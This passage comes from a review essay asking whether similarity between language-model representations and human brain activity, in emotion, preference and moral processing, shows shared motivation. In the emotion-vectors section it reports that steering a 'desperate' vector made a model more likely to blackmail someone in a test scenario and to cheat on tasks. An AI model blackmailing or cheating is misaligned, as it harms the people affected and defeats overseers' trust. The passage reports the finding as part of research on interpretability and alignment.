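Choices between many pairs of outcomes provide a stricter test, because they can contradict one another. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

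P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (preferring the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot), whereas choosing at random would make 25% circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

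Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this, and suggest that models' "evaluative" representations may converge as their descriptive ones do. This is the closest work on preferences comes to the Platonic representation hypothesis. However, the measured convergence is between models, and people might not like what the models converge on. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio shouldn't be read as a settled policy, because it comes from curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a fairly small difference in utility becomes a large ratio.

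These preferences may not be stable. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option. But a model that always answered "A" would then look indifferent when it was really inconsistent, so the coherence they found is a property of the averaged answers. Marks and Vollberg found a shift when models could compare outcomes, so other changes of format could matter too. The character a model is playing can matter even more, since its preferences may be coherent within each role but differ between roles.

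Williams distinguishes an account of utility that *reflects* preferences from one that *generates* them. Any agent whose choices are consistent enough can be described as maximising some utility, whatever produces those choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that a probe could read the utilities from the models' internal activity, but, as with brain recordings, this does not show that the models use that information.

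### Emotion vectors

Changing the activity is a better test of whether a model uses it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They calculated a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activity across emotions from the average activity for that emotion. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector became more active if the dose was dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence was the same.

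Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was previously chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77% of the time after the increase and 15% after the decrease.

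Strengthening the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on tasks. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

These vectors therefore represent human emotions and influence the model's stated preferences. It is less clear whether they are the model's own emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in the model's activity, and the model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Similarly, a novelist's sense of a character's despair can shape the next page without the novelist feeling despair. The model also chose between activities only by answering "A" or "B", and did not have to carry out the chosen activity or give anything up for it.

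In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real action by giving models a command that ends the conversation. According to Williams, models used it more in the kinds of conversation that they tended to report made them less happy, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests another explanation, which is that a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end those conversations and call them sad. Ren and colleagues did not alter the internal signal to see whether the model would then end the conversation.

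### A direction that changes which task a model does

The best candidate so far for a signal that drives choice comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The signal is a direction in the model's activity that is higher for creative writing in the default assistant and for phishing in an evil character. To find it, the researchers had models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, calculated a utility for each task from these choices, and fitted a weighted sum of the model's activity to predict that utility. For tasks not used in the fitting, predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma and at 0.94 in a larger Qwen model.

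They then added the direction to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. As they changed the steering from strongly against a task to strongly for it, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not.

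There are still reasons for caution. Williams notes that the same manipulation had no effect in Qwen, and that removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. The direction can influence choices, but Gemma evidently does not need it to make them. It also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader than which tasks the model favours, such as what suits the character it is playing. In the simplest version of this idea, the direction tracks obedience to the character's description. Gilg and colleagues argue against that version because a push along the direction could make the model choose a task that went against the description.

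The results most relevant to shared motivation come from Gemma playing other characters. The evil character's ranking of tasks was slightly opposed to the default assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). But the direction fitted to the assistant's choices still predicted the evil character's utilities (a correlation of 0.24), and pushing along it also changed that character's choices. This means the two characters partly share a way of representing their preferences, even though those preferences differ.

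### Comparisons with the human brain

None of these studies appears to compare a model's signals with recordings from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex or the striatum. The human data they use are behaviour, questionnaires and ratings. For instance, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a much simpler language system applied to the emotion words alone might show a similar structure. The maze and value-neuron studies are linked to the brain only by analogy with findings from other neuroscience research.

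If somebody makes the comparison, the result will depend on which signal they choose. Activity in a person's striatum might match a model's estimate of success because both track how well a task is going. A match with the emotion vectors might show only that the model represents human feelings well. The direction in Gemma is the most relevant candidate, but even a match with it would not be enough to show shared motivation, because the assistant and the evil character share that direction but disagree about phishing.

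## Brain activity during social, emotional and moral processing

No one has yet compared a language model's preference signals with activity in the brain's valuation regions. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people watched a quarrel, looked at upsetting pictures or judged a harmful act. People care about such things, so a network that matched their responses would at least represent some of what they value. Whether the match shows more than that depends on what the researchers compared, and in several of these studies they did not compare the network's internal activity with brain activity.

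### Language models as film annotators

Neuroscientists often study social perception by scanning people's brains while they watch films. To analyse the scans, they need to know what was happening on screen at each moment, so they ask other people to watch the film and rate how much crying, flirting or hostility it contains. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that one such set of ratings took about 1,100 hours, and tested whether an OpenAI model that accepts images could produce the ratings instead.

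The model and 2,254 people rated 138 social features in 468 film stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films. The model could not process video directly, so it received eight frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. Its ratings, averaged over five runs, correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79. The correlation for a typical feature was 0.74, higher than the correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's average (0.59 for stills and 0.66 for clips). Agreement between groups of five people was 0.75 for stills, about the same as the model's agreement with people, and 0.81 for clips, which was higher than the model's.

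For the clips, agreement ranged from 0.93 for crying to 0.27 for ignoring someone. "Wanting something" was one of the few features where the model did considerably worse than a single person. That may be because people often show what they want by what they do over several seconds, which is easy to miss in eight frames.

The brain data came from 97 people who watched 96 clips, most of them from the same set. For each feature and each voxel, Santavirta and colleagues fitted a simple regression, whose slope is

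β = cov(x, y) / var(x)

Here x is the rating of the feature over time, adjusted for the delay in blood flow, and y is the voxel's activity. They calculated β once with the human ratings and once with the model's, which gave two brain maps for each feature. The two maps had an average correlation of about 0.9.

Both calculations use the same human brain activity, y, and differ only in the ratings. Identical ratings would have produced identical maps, whatever their source. The network's internal activity does not appear in the formula, so the similarity between the maps is not a match between a model and a brain. The result confirms that the model is good at labelling what people perceive in a film, but it gives no information about whether the model would prefer to see affection or violence.

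Features that the model labeled poorly also produced poor brain maps. For nudity, the maps based on the model's ratings and on human ratings correlated at only 0.29. Only 4% of the voxels that responded to "feeling lonely" according to the model's ratings also did so according to the human ratings, compared with an average of 73% across features.

In *Mapping the movie-watching brain with AI-derived semantics*, Li (2026) similarly used Google's Gemini to rate 293 film clips on 11 scales, including threat, social interaction and how positive or negative the clip was. Li then used a regression to predict brain activity in 176 people from these ratings. Li writes that "alignment" here means a match with the explicit ratings, and is not evidence of a match with the model's hidden representations.

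The ratings predicted activity well in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, but explained little of it in the insula, a region that many neuroscientists link to feelings from the body. Perhaps the ratings captured what was on screen better than how the viewers felt about it. The insula may also respond to films too inconsistently for any 11 ratings to predict its activity.

### Cartoon films

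Two studies from late 2026 tested whether models can follow social and emotional content from moment to moment. The first, *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used two short animated films and a ten-minute excerpt from *Despicable Me*. Young adults gave ratings with a joystick as they watched. One group rated how strongly they perceived the characters' mental states (theory of mind), and the other rated how positive or negative each moment was (valence). Three open-weight models rated single frames on the same scales.

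The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with people's ratings. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.43 for valence and 0.27 for theory of mind, even after the researchers chose the best-fitting time lag. One model's theory-of-mind ratings for *Despicable Me* had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.05). That excerpt has a lot of dialogue, and the models received only images.

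Huang and colleagues then used each set of ratings to predict fMRI recordings of other people, most of them children, watching the same films. For one of the short films, *The Present*, the models' ratings predicted activity in more brain regions than the human ratings did. The regions that several sources of ratings predicted were shared mostly among the models. Huang and colleagues warn that the ratings may track simpler things, such as movement or whether a character is on screen, and that successful prediction does not establish human-like social understanding.

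Their follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), tested simpler features directly. It used recordings of 66 people aged 5 to 22 and combined three kinds of information in one encoding model:

- basic visual features, such as edges and contrast, from the first layer of an image-recognition network
- a language model's written description of each scene
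- social information, consisting of human and machine ratings of theory of mind and valence, the number of people on screen and whether a face was visible.

The visual features predicted brain activity best and in the most regions. The descriptions also predicted activity in some regions, but neither the human nor the machine ratings of social information contributed significantly in any region after correction for multiple tests. The viewers' brains may still have responded to the social side of the films, since the social set contained only six numbers per moment, compared with 128 for the visual set and 64 for the descriptions. However, the results show that a good prediction of brain activity during a social scene can easily come from what the scene looks like.

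### Brain regions for thinking about people

Studies of a model's internal activity are more relevant to shared representation than studies of its output, such as film ratings. These studies need to look beyond the brain's language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond specifically to language. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that this network builds only a shallow representation of meaning, based on how people use words. As evidence, they note that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. To understand a sentence more deeply, the brain has to pass information to other systems, including those for places, physical objects and other people's minds.

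Casto and colleagues compare the shallow representation to that of early language models such as GPT-2. If they are right, the high brain scores in language cortex come from a region that does not work out what a character believes or intends. A match with the regions that do would be more informative.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) describes a study in which eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a high-resolution brain scanner. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small Google language model, then looked for the features that best predicted activity in each voxel. Most of the predictable activity varied along two dimensions: how difficult a sentence was to process and how concrete its meaning was.

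Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but fitted neither dimension. A cluster of 32 of these were predicted by the same few features, including those for pronouns, for relationships and emotions, and for people taking part in events. Lepori and colleagues then searched 1,490 other voxels for the same pattern. Five of the eight participants had a substantial number of matching voxels, 178 in total, and 143 of these (80%) were in the part of the left temporoparietal junction that other studies associate with theory of mind. This area is near the back of the temporal lobe, and most of the voxels were next to the language network rather than inside it. Only 23% of the voxels that the features predicted well but with a different pattern were in the same area.

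The search did not use anatomical information, so the concentration in one area is unlikely to be an artefact of where the researchers looked. However, they did not use a separate task to locate each participant's theory-of-mind regions, and the pattern did not appear clearly in the other three people. The pattern is also a response to sentences about people, which does not show what the listener wants for them.

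### Predicting feelings from pictures

Emotion seems closer to motivation, because people generally seek out what pleases them and avoid what disgusts them. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of people's emotional response to a picture can be predicted by networks that have no emotions. The study used 180 vision networks, most of which had learned only from images. These networks have no body, and nothing in their training made any picture good or bad for them.

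People had rated 900 photographs for valence, arousal (how strongly the picture affected them) and beauty, and a second set, which included faces, landscapes and works of art, for beauty alone. For each layer of each network, Conwell and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from the network's activity to the average human rating, and tested it on a picture they had left out. They squared the correlation between predicted and actual ratings and corrected it for disagreement among the raters. The average object-recognition network explained 53.5% of the explainable variance, and the best purely visual network explained 72.9%. Networks with random weights did much worse, so the predictions depended on what the networks had learned about the visual world. Networks trained without category labels did as well as those trained with them.

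CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, reached 87.0%. It may have had an unfair advantage, because people who post a picture of a sunset often call it beautiful in the caption.

Valence is the rating closest to wanting or avoiding something, and the networks were worst at predicting it. On average, they explained 45% for valence, 51% for arousal and 57% for beauty in the same photographs. The average network predicted the group's arousal ratings better than 78% of individual raters did, but predicted the group's valence ratings better than only 17% did. Predictions were also much weaker for single people than for the group, with an average correlation of 0.40 for valence. The networks did best for people with typical tastes. For one person's beauty ratings, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

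These results weaken the case for inferring shared motivation from similarity. A network's accurate prediction of brain activity would be evidence of human-like feelings only if networks without feelings tended to predict it less accurately, and these networks predicted it well without having feelings.

The regression also learns from the ratings which images are pleasant. The network's features distinguish kittens from wounds but don't indicate which is pleasant. If a species had exactly the opposite tastes, the regression could predict its ratings just as accurately from the same features by reversing the sign of each weight.

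Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception contributes more to people's feelings than many psychological theories allow. This doesn't show that a network that shares our perception already has most of the feeling, because the percentage of variance explained in ratings is not a percentage of the feeling itself. A weather forecast, for example, might explain 73% of the variation in umbrella sales without containing any desire to stay dry.

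The prediction may also depend on the choice of pictures. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) used CLIP to arrange several sets of emotional images by visual similarity. It found that some neighbouring images produced different emotions in people, while some very different images produced the same emotion. The arrangement was a two-dimensional map, which loses much of the information in CLIP's activity, so the networks may still separate some of these neighbours.

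### Networks trained on emotion

Philip Kragel and colleagues trained EmoNet, a vision network, to classify images by emotion. They adapted it from AlexNet, which recognises objects, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *computer system knows how you feel* (2019). *Emotion Schemas are Embedded in the Human Visual System* reports that EmoNet sorts images into 11 categories of emotion, and that the researchers validated it on more than 25,000 images and films. In two fMRI studies, patterns of activity in people's visual cortex carried information about EmoNet's output.

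*Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* notes that, in Kragel's data, visual areas at the back of the brain distinguished the emotion categories better than other parts of the cortex did. This is surprising if one expects emotion to depend mainly on older structures deep in the brain. Kragel concluded that visual cortex plays an important role in processing emotion. However, the location makes the match with machines less informative about motivation, because it lies in the part of the brain where vision networks already do well.

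Networks may not need training on emotional labels to develop units that respond to emotion. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found units that respond selectively to emotional pictures in a network trained only to recognise objects, but not in an untrained copy. Strengthening these units made the network's activity more useful for recognising emotion than strengthening random ones did. Telling a snarling dog from a sleeping one helps with naming what is in a picture, and it also separates frightening pictures from calm ones.

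A system can also learn to attach an emotional value to something that has none of its own. *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes an object-recognition network joined to a module that learned to predict how pleasant people find natural scenes, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then trained the system to associate two striped patterns, tilted at different angles, with opposite emotional values, which they could have swapped. It learned to rate one pattern as pleasant and the other as unpleasant, and its ratings generalised to angles it had not been trained on.

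In all these cases, the emotional output is a rating or a label, and the network does not approach the pleasant picture or turn away from the unpleasant one. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more relevant to motivation because changing them changed which activities the model chose.

### Moral judgement

A moral judgement is supposed to guide action, so a match between a model and a brain during moral judgement would seem to be better evidence of shared values. Karpov, Cho and colleagues took the recordings for their comparison from *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* by Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013). In that study, people in a scanner read short stories about intentional harm, accidental harm, impure acts and neutral acts, and rated how wrong each act was on a four-point scale.

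Koster-Hale and colleagues found that patterns of activity in the right temporoparietal junction differed between intentional and accidental harm. People whose patterns differed more also drew a sharper distinction between the two in their moral judgements. The researchers did not find the difference in adults with autism. Unlike most brain comparisons, their result links a brain representation to a judgement that people made. But on their account, the region represents the intention behind an act, which people with opposite aims may equally need to know.

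Karpov and colleagues asked whether a language model's activity could predict these recordings, and whether moral training would improve the prediction. They used four models, ranging from BERT-base, with 108 million parameters, to DeBERTa, with 864 million. The moral training used the common-sense part of ETHICS, a benchmark in which the model has to decide whether an everyday act is wrong. They also trained models to predict the fMRI activity in 1,024 brain regions, either before, after or alongside the moral training. They did 450 training runs in total.

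The brain scores are correlations between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over layers and not divided by a noise ceiling:

| Further training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| moral questions | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| moral questions and fMRI together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| moral questions, then fMRI | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| fMRI, then moral questions | – | – | 0.237 |

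Only DeBERTa improved, from 0.271 to 0.273, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.095. Even training a model on brain recordings did not reliably make it better at predicting new ones. The recordings did not help with the moral questions either. DeBERTa averaged 64% on new questions after training on the questions alone and 53% when the recordings were added, but individual runs ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 92%.

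Scores were no higher in the moral regions than in the visual control regions. The same was true of the theory-of-mind regions, which Karpov and colleagues located with a database of thousands of fMRI studies. If the scores reflected the moral content of the stories, they should have been higher in the moral regions. They more likely reflect something that affects many regions at once, such as when each sentence appeared on the screen.

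This null result came from a small dataset and models that were already old. Lepori and colleagues later found people-centred features near the left temporoparietal junction, which suggests that better recordings and a newer model can reveal some match in theory-of-mind areas. Their sentences did not require moral judgements, however, so their result bears on the social part of the comparison but not the moral part.

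In *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues (2024) had 30 people listen to definitions of 36 character traits, such as loyal, kind, greedy and cruel, and imagine someone who behaved that way. A classifier could predict whether a trait was socially desirable using activity in many parts of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuation. The researchers also gave the definitions to a Spanish version of GPT-2 and compared its activity with the brain's by RSA. They report a match in the upper and front parts of both temporal lobes.

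In this study, a valuation region carried information about how desirable a trait is, but the reported match with the language model was in areas more closely associated with language and knowledge about people. This is suggestive, but the absence of a significant match elsewhere does not prove that there is none. The activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could represent the participant's own dislike of cruel people, or simply the knowledge that people dislike them.

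### Knowing and caring in people

Understanding that somebody is frightened is different from wanting their fear to stop, and knowing that people consider an act wrong is different from being unwilling to do it. The understanding and knowledge have the direction of fit of a belief, while the wanting and unwillingness have that of a desire. Most people have both, so it is easy to treat them as one ability. Psychopathy is the best-known case in which a person may have the understanding without the desire.

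Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a combination of traits that includes callousness, a lack of remorse, manipulativeness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) summed up one view of it in the title *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They asked psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people from the general population to respond to moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save several others. The three groups gave similar answers, although the psychopathic offenders' history suggested that their moral judgments did little to restrain them.

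Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In 1995, James Blair tested whether offenders could distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would be fine with the teacher's permission. The ten psychopathic offenders in the study tended not to draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to make a good impression.

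Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) reduced the incentive to do this by telling 109 offenders in advance how many of the acts belonged in the moral group. Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, although some components of the scores did. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that people with more psychopathic traits make slightly different moral judgements. Knowing and caring may therefore not be fully separate, but the difference in knowledge looks too small to explain the difference in conduct.

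Some philosophers deny that such people make moral judgements. On their view, someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it, so a psychopathic offender who calls theft wrong without that motivation is only reporting what other people call wrong, as an atheist might explain which foods a religion forbids. Others accept that the offender's judgement is real and conclude that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. Both sides agree that a person can classify acts correctly without being motivated to avoid the wrong ones. This matters for the comparison with language models because a high score on ETHICS shows only that a model classifies acts well.

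Brain imaging suggests that it is too simple to say psychopaths "don't care". Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people videos of one hand caressing, hurting or rejecting another. When they simply watched, the offenders showed less activity than the others in brain regions that are also active when people experience such things themselves. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the difference between the groups was much smaller.

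The offenders therefore seem to have had much of the ability but a weaker tendency to use it. Some psychologists explain psychopathy partly in this way, as a problem of attention in which a person pursuing a goal fails to notice anything else, including someone's distress. The finding also shows that the result of a brain comparison can depend on the instructions people are given. A researcher who had scanned the offenders only after giving the instruction would have found them much like everyone else and missed the difference that affects how they treat people when nobody is instructing them.

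Activity in a valuation region is also not enough to show what motivates someone. When Decety and colleagues (2013) asked 121 prisoners to imagine painful accidents happening to someone else, those with high psychopathy scores showed more activity in the ventral striatum. They may have enjoyed the thought, but the striatum also responds to surprising and important events that are not pleasant, so the scans alone cannot show whether they found the other person's pain rewarding.

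Brain injury can leave a person's social knowledge intact while making them much worse at acting on it. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested a patient known as EVR, who had lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. He had been a successful professional, but after the operation he made ruinous decisions in business and in his personal life. Yet in the laboratory he performed normally when asked to think of solutions to social problems, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas.

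EVR had acquired that knowledge before his injury. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they behaved badly, but unlike him, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that children learn what is right partly through emotional reactions to reward, punishment and other people's distress. If so, a person's moral knowledge is some evidence that they once cared, even if they have since stopped. A language model can learn from text which acts people condemn, without having had those reactions, so its moral knowledge is weaker evidence that it cares.

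## Similarity between people who want different things

It is hard to establish what a language model wants by any method, so it is hard to check whether conclusions about its goals based on a similarity score are right. Such conclusions are easier to check in people, because researchers can ask them what they support and whom they like, then see how well their brain activity predicts their answers. If people with opposed aims often have very similar brain activity, a close match between a person and a network can't be strong evidence that the two want the same things.

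### Inter-subject correlation

Most of these studies use inter-subject correlation. Two people watch the same film in a scanner, and the researcher takes the activity of the same region in each brain, moment by moment. If x and y are the two series,

r = cov(x, y) / (σₓσᵧ)

where σ is the standard deviation, so r is high when activity rises and falls together in the two brains. Some researchers calculate r for every pair of participants. Others compare each person with the average of a group, which reduces noise.

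Human brains have roughly the same anatomy, so researchers can compare a region in one person directly with the same region in another, without fitting a map between them. Inter-subject correlation can therefore detect a change of sign, which RSA and encoding models cannot. If a region's activity reflected only how pleased a viewer was, its correlation between supporters of two rival candidates would be near −1 while they watched the candidates debate.

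In practice, a region's activity is a mixture. Suppose one part of it follows things that affect all viewers alike, such as loudness, and has variance S. Another part follows the viewer's approval and has variance V. If the two parts are unrelated and there is no noise, then

r for two allies = (S + V) / (S + V) = 1

r for two opponents = (S − V) / (S + V)

With S = 9 and V = 1, the opponents' activity correlates at 0.8, even though they disagree about every moment of the debate. The disagreement shows up only in the difference between the allies' correlation and the opponents', so a researcher has to scan both kinds of pair to find it.

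### What political opponents have in common

In *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content*, Leong, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for this gap by scanning 38 people as they watched 24 short videos about American immigration policy, including news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches. They split the participants at the median of their views on six policies, such as a border wall, and compared each person's brain activity with the average of their own group and of the other group.

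The correlations were highest in the primary visual and auditory cortex, where supporters and opponents of the wall were no more similar to their own group than to the other. People were significantly more similar to their own group in only one region, the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe.

Vision networks match the brain best in roughly the same regions where people's brains match one another. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used RSA on recordings of eight people viewing thousands of photographs. Agreement between people was strongest in early visual cortex and weaker in prefrontal areas. Across regions, this agreement predicted almost all of the variation in how well vision models matched the brain (R² = 0.94). Part of this relationship comes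 from recording quality, because regions with a more reliable signal also had higher agreement. Still, the relationship suggests that much of a vision network's brain score comes from activity that people share whether or not they share any aims.

### Where political attitudes make a difference

Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex differed most between the two groups in the immigration study when the videos used words about risk, such as "threat", or words with both moral and emotional content, such as "violate". Participants whose activity during a video was closer to the conservative average were more likely to say that the video had moved them towards the conservative position, and the same held for the liberal side. Leong and colleagues found this even after controlling for each person's initial view of the policy.

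However, when they tested whether pairs of people with closer attitudes had more similar activity, they found no significant effect anywhere in the brain.

van Baar, Halpern and FeldmanHall (2020), in *Intolerance of uncertainty modulates neural synchrony during politically polarized perception*, did find such an effect pair by pair. They recruited committed partisans and analysed 22 liberals and 21 conservatives, who watched three videos. During a nature film about beavers, people with similar politics were no more alike than anyone else. During a neutrally worded news report on abortion, they were more alike in one region. During a heated debate between two vice-presidential candidates, they were more alike in many, including the ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex, which belong to the brain's valuation circuit.

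A link with motivation would be most interesting in this kind of region, and it appeared only when the content gave people something to take sides about. A comparison based on the beaver film would not have shown it. The debate always came last and differed from the news report in topic as well as tone, so the wording alone may not explain the contrast. In *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues*, though, presenting the same clips in terms of threat or blame made viewers' brain activity less alike than presenting them neutrally.

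Shared politics did not always produce similar brain activity. In the three regions that van Baar and colleagues examined most closely, people with similar politics had more similar activity only if both reported on a questionnaire that they found uncertainty hard to tolerate. A low correlation between two people's brain activity therefore does not prove that they have different aims.

In *Shared neural representations and temporal segmentation of political content predict ideological similarity*, de Bruin, van Baar and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that people who shared an ideology had more similar brain responses to political words and divided videos into events at more similar points. But they used the same participants, so the paper is not an independent replication. *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, by Zebarjadi, Kluge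 and colleagues (2025), provides better support. They scanned 40 people in Finland listening to stories about immigration and found a difference in brain responses even between people who supported immigration and people who supported it slightly less.

### When opponents respond alike

In a further analysis of the American partisans, *Politically Extreme Individuals Exhibit Similar Neural Processing Despite Ideological Differences*, de Bruin and FeldmanHall (2025) measured how extreme each person was, regardless of side. They used the distance from the centre of a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), so a liberal at 5 and a conservative at 95 have the same score of 45.

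Among pairs of people with strong views, those whose views were more similarly extreme had more similar brain activity during the debate. The similarity appeared in the temporoparietal junction and the neighbouring posterior superior temporal sulcus, which both help people understand others. The link was stronger in pairs whose skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose and fell together. People with more extreme views had more activity in the amygdala and another region associated with fear and threat.

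Brown University's *Despite vast ideological differences, political extremists exhibit similar brain processing* (2025) overstates the finding when it says that people at opposite extremes process political content "in the same way". When de Bruin and FeldmanHall looked only at pairs of opponents, the link between extremity and similar brain processing narrowly missed significance after correction for testing several regions (p = 0.060). In the temporoparietal junction, shared ideology also predicted similarity independently of extremity. In the other region, extremity no longer predicted similarity once they accounted for ideology.

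The result is still a plausible example of how similarity can mislead. Two committed viewers may both tense up when a candidate is about to answer an awkward question, though one hopes for a good answer and the other for a bad one.

### Friends

Friends tend to share tastes and values, so friendship offers another test. In *Similar neural responses predict friendship*, Parkinson, Kleinbaum and Wheatley (2018) asked all 279 students in a graduate year group to name their friends, then scanned the brains of 42 of them as they watched 14 video clips, including a football match, a wedding and a documentary about baby sloths. These students formed 861 pairs, of which 63 were mutual friends.

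Friends had more similar brain activity than other pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity, averaged over 80 brain regions, was associated with 47% higher odds of friendship, after controlling for age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and handedness. About 7% of all pairs were friends, and raising those odds by 47% gives about 10%, so most pairs one standard deviation above average in similarity would still not be friends.

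Seven regions individually predicted how close two students were in the social network. They included the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the striatum, the amygdala and two parietal areas, but none of the primary sensory areas. Parkinson and colleagues decline to say which mental processes were responsible, because many of these regions have several functions.

Friends might also become alike by spending time together. *Neural similarity predicts whether strangers become friends*, a later study, addressed this by scanning people before they met. People whose brains responded more similarly to film clips were closer in the friendship network eight months later. Similar social backgrounds seemed to explain why friends had been more alike than people three steps apart in the network, but they did not explain why people who grew closer over time had been more alike as strangers.

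### Interpretation, attention and background

Even where similarity is correlated with attitudes or friendship, shared motivation may not be the cause, because people may understand a film in the same way without wanting the same things. Leong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave two groups different interpretations of an ambiguous story before they heard it. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex then diverged between the groups, although the researchers had not tried to change what the listeners wanted. The divergence over immigration could likewise reflect different beliefs about what the videos showed, such as whether the people in them were dangerous.

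Attention is a more serious problem for the results in valuation regions. *The Orbitofrontal–Anterior Temporal Network Complements the Attention Network for Where to Look* reports that differences in where people looked during a film were related to activity in a network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. The relationship was strongest in scenes with faces, and a televised debate shows mostly faces. Allies may therefore have similar orbitofrontal activity because they watch the same candidate. de Bruin and FeldmanHall recorded eye movements during a second viewing, and their result on extremity held after they controlled for gaze, but that control does not apply to the earlier orbitofrontal finding.

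Background is hardest to rule out, because no list of control variables is complete. The two groups in the immigration study did not differ significantly in age, sex, income or education, but the sample was too small to test for effects of race. People who agree about immigration may also have read the same newspapers for years.

All these people also share hunger, pain and a reward circuit. Similar activity in two people's striatum may suggest similar tastes because both brains use the striatum in much the same way. A network's activity can predict striatum activity even if the network doesn't use its own activity the way a brain uses the striatum, so even the modest odds from the friendship study may not apply to networks.

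### Changing one person's goal

Researchers can avoid most differences in background by giving the same person two goals. In *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain*, Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013) had five people search for humans or for vehicles in an hour of film clips. The participants kept their eyes on a fixed point, so changes in gaze could not easily explain the results. For each goal, an encoding model estimated every voxel's tuning, meaning how strongly the voxel responded to each of 935 kinds of object and action.

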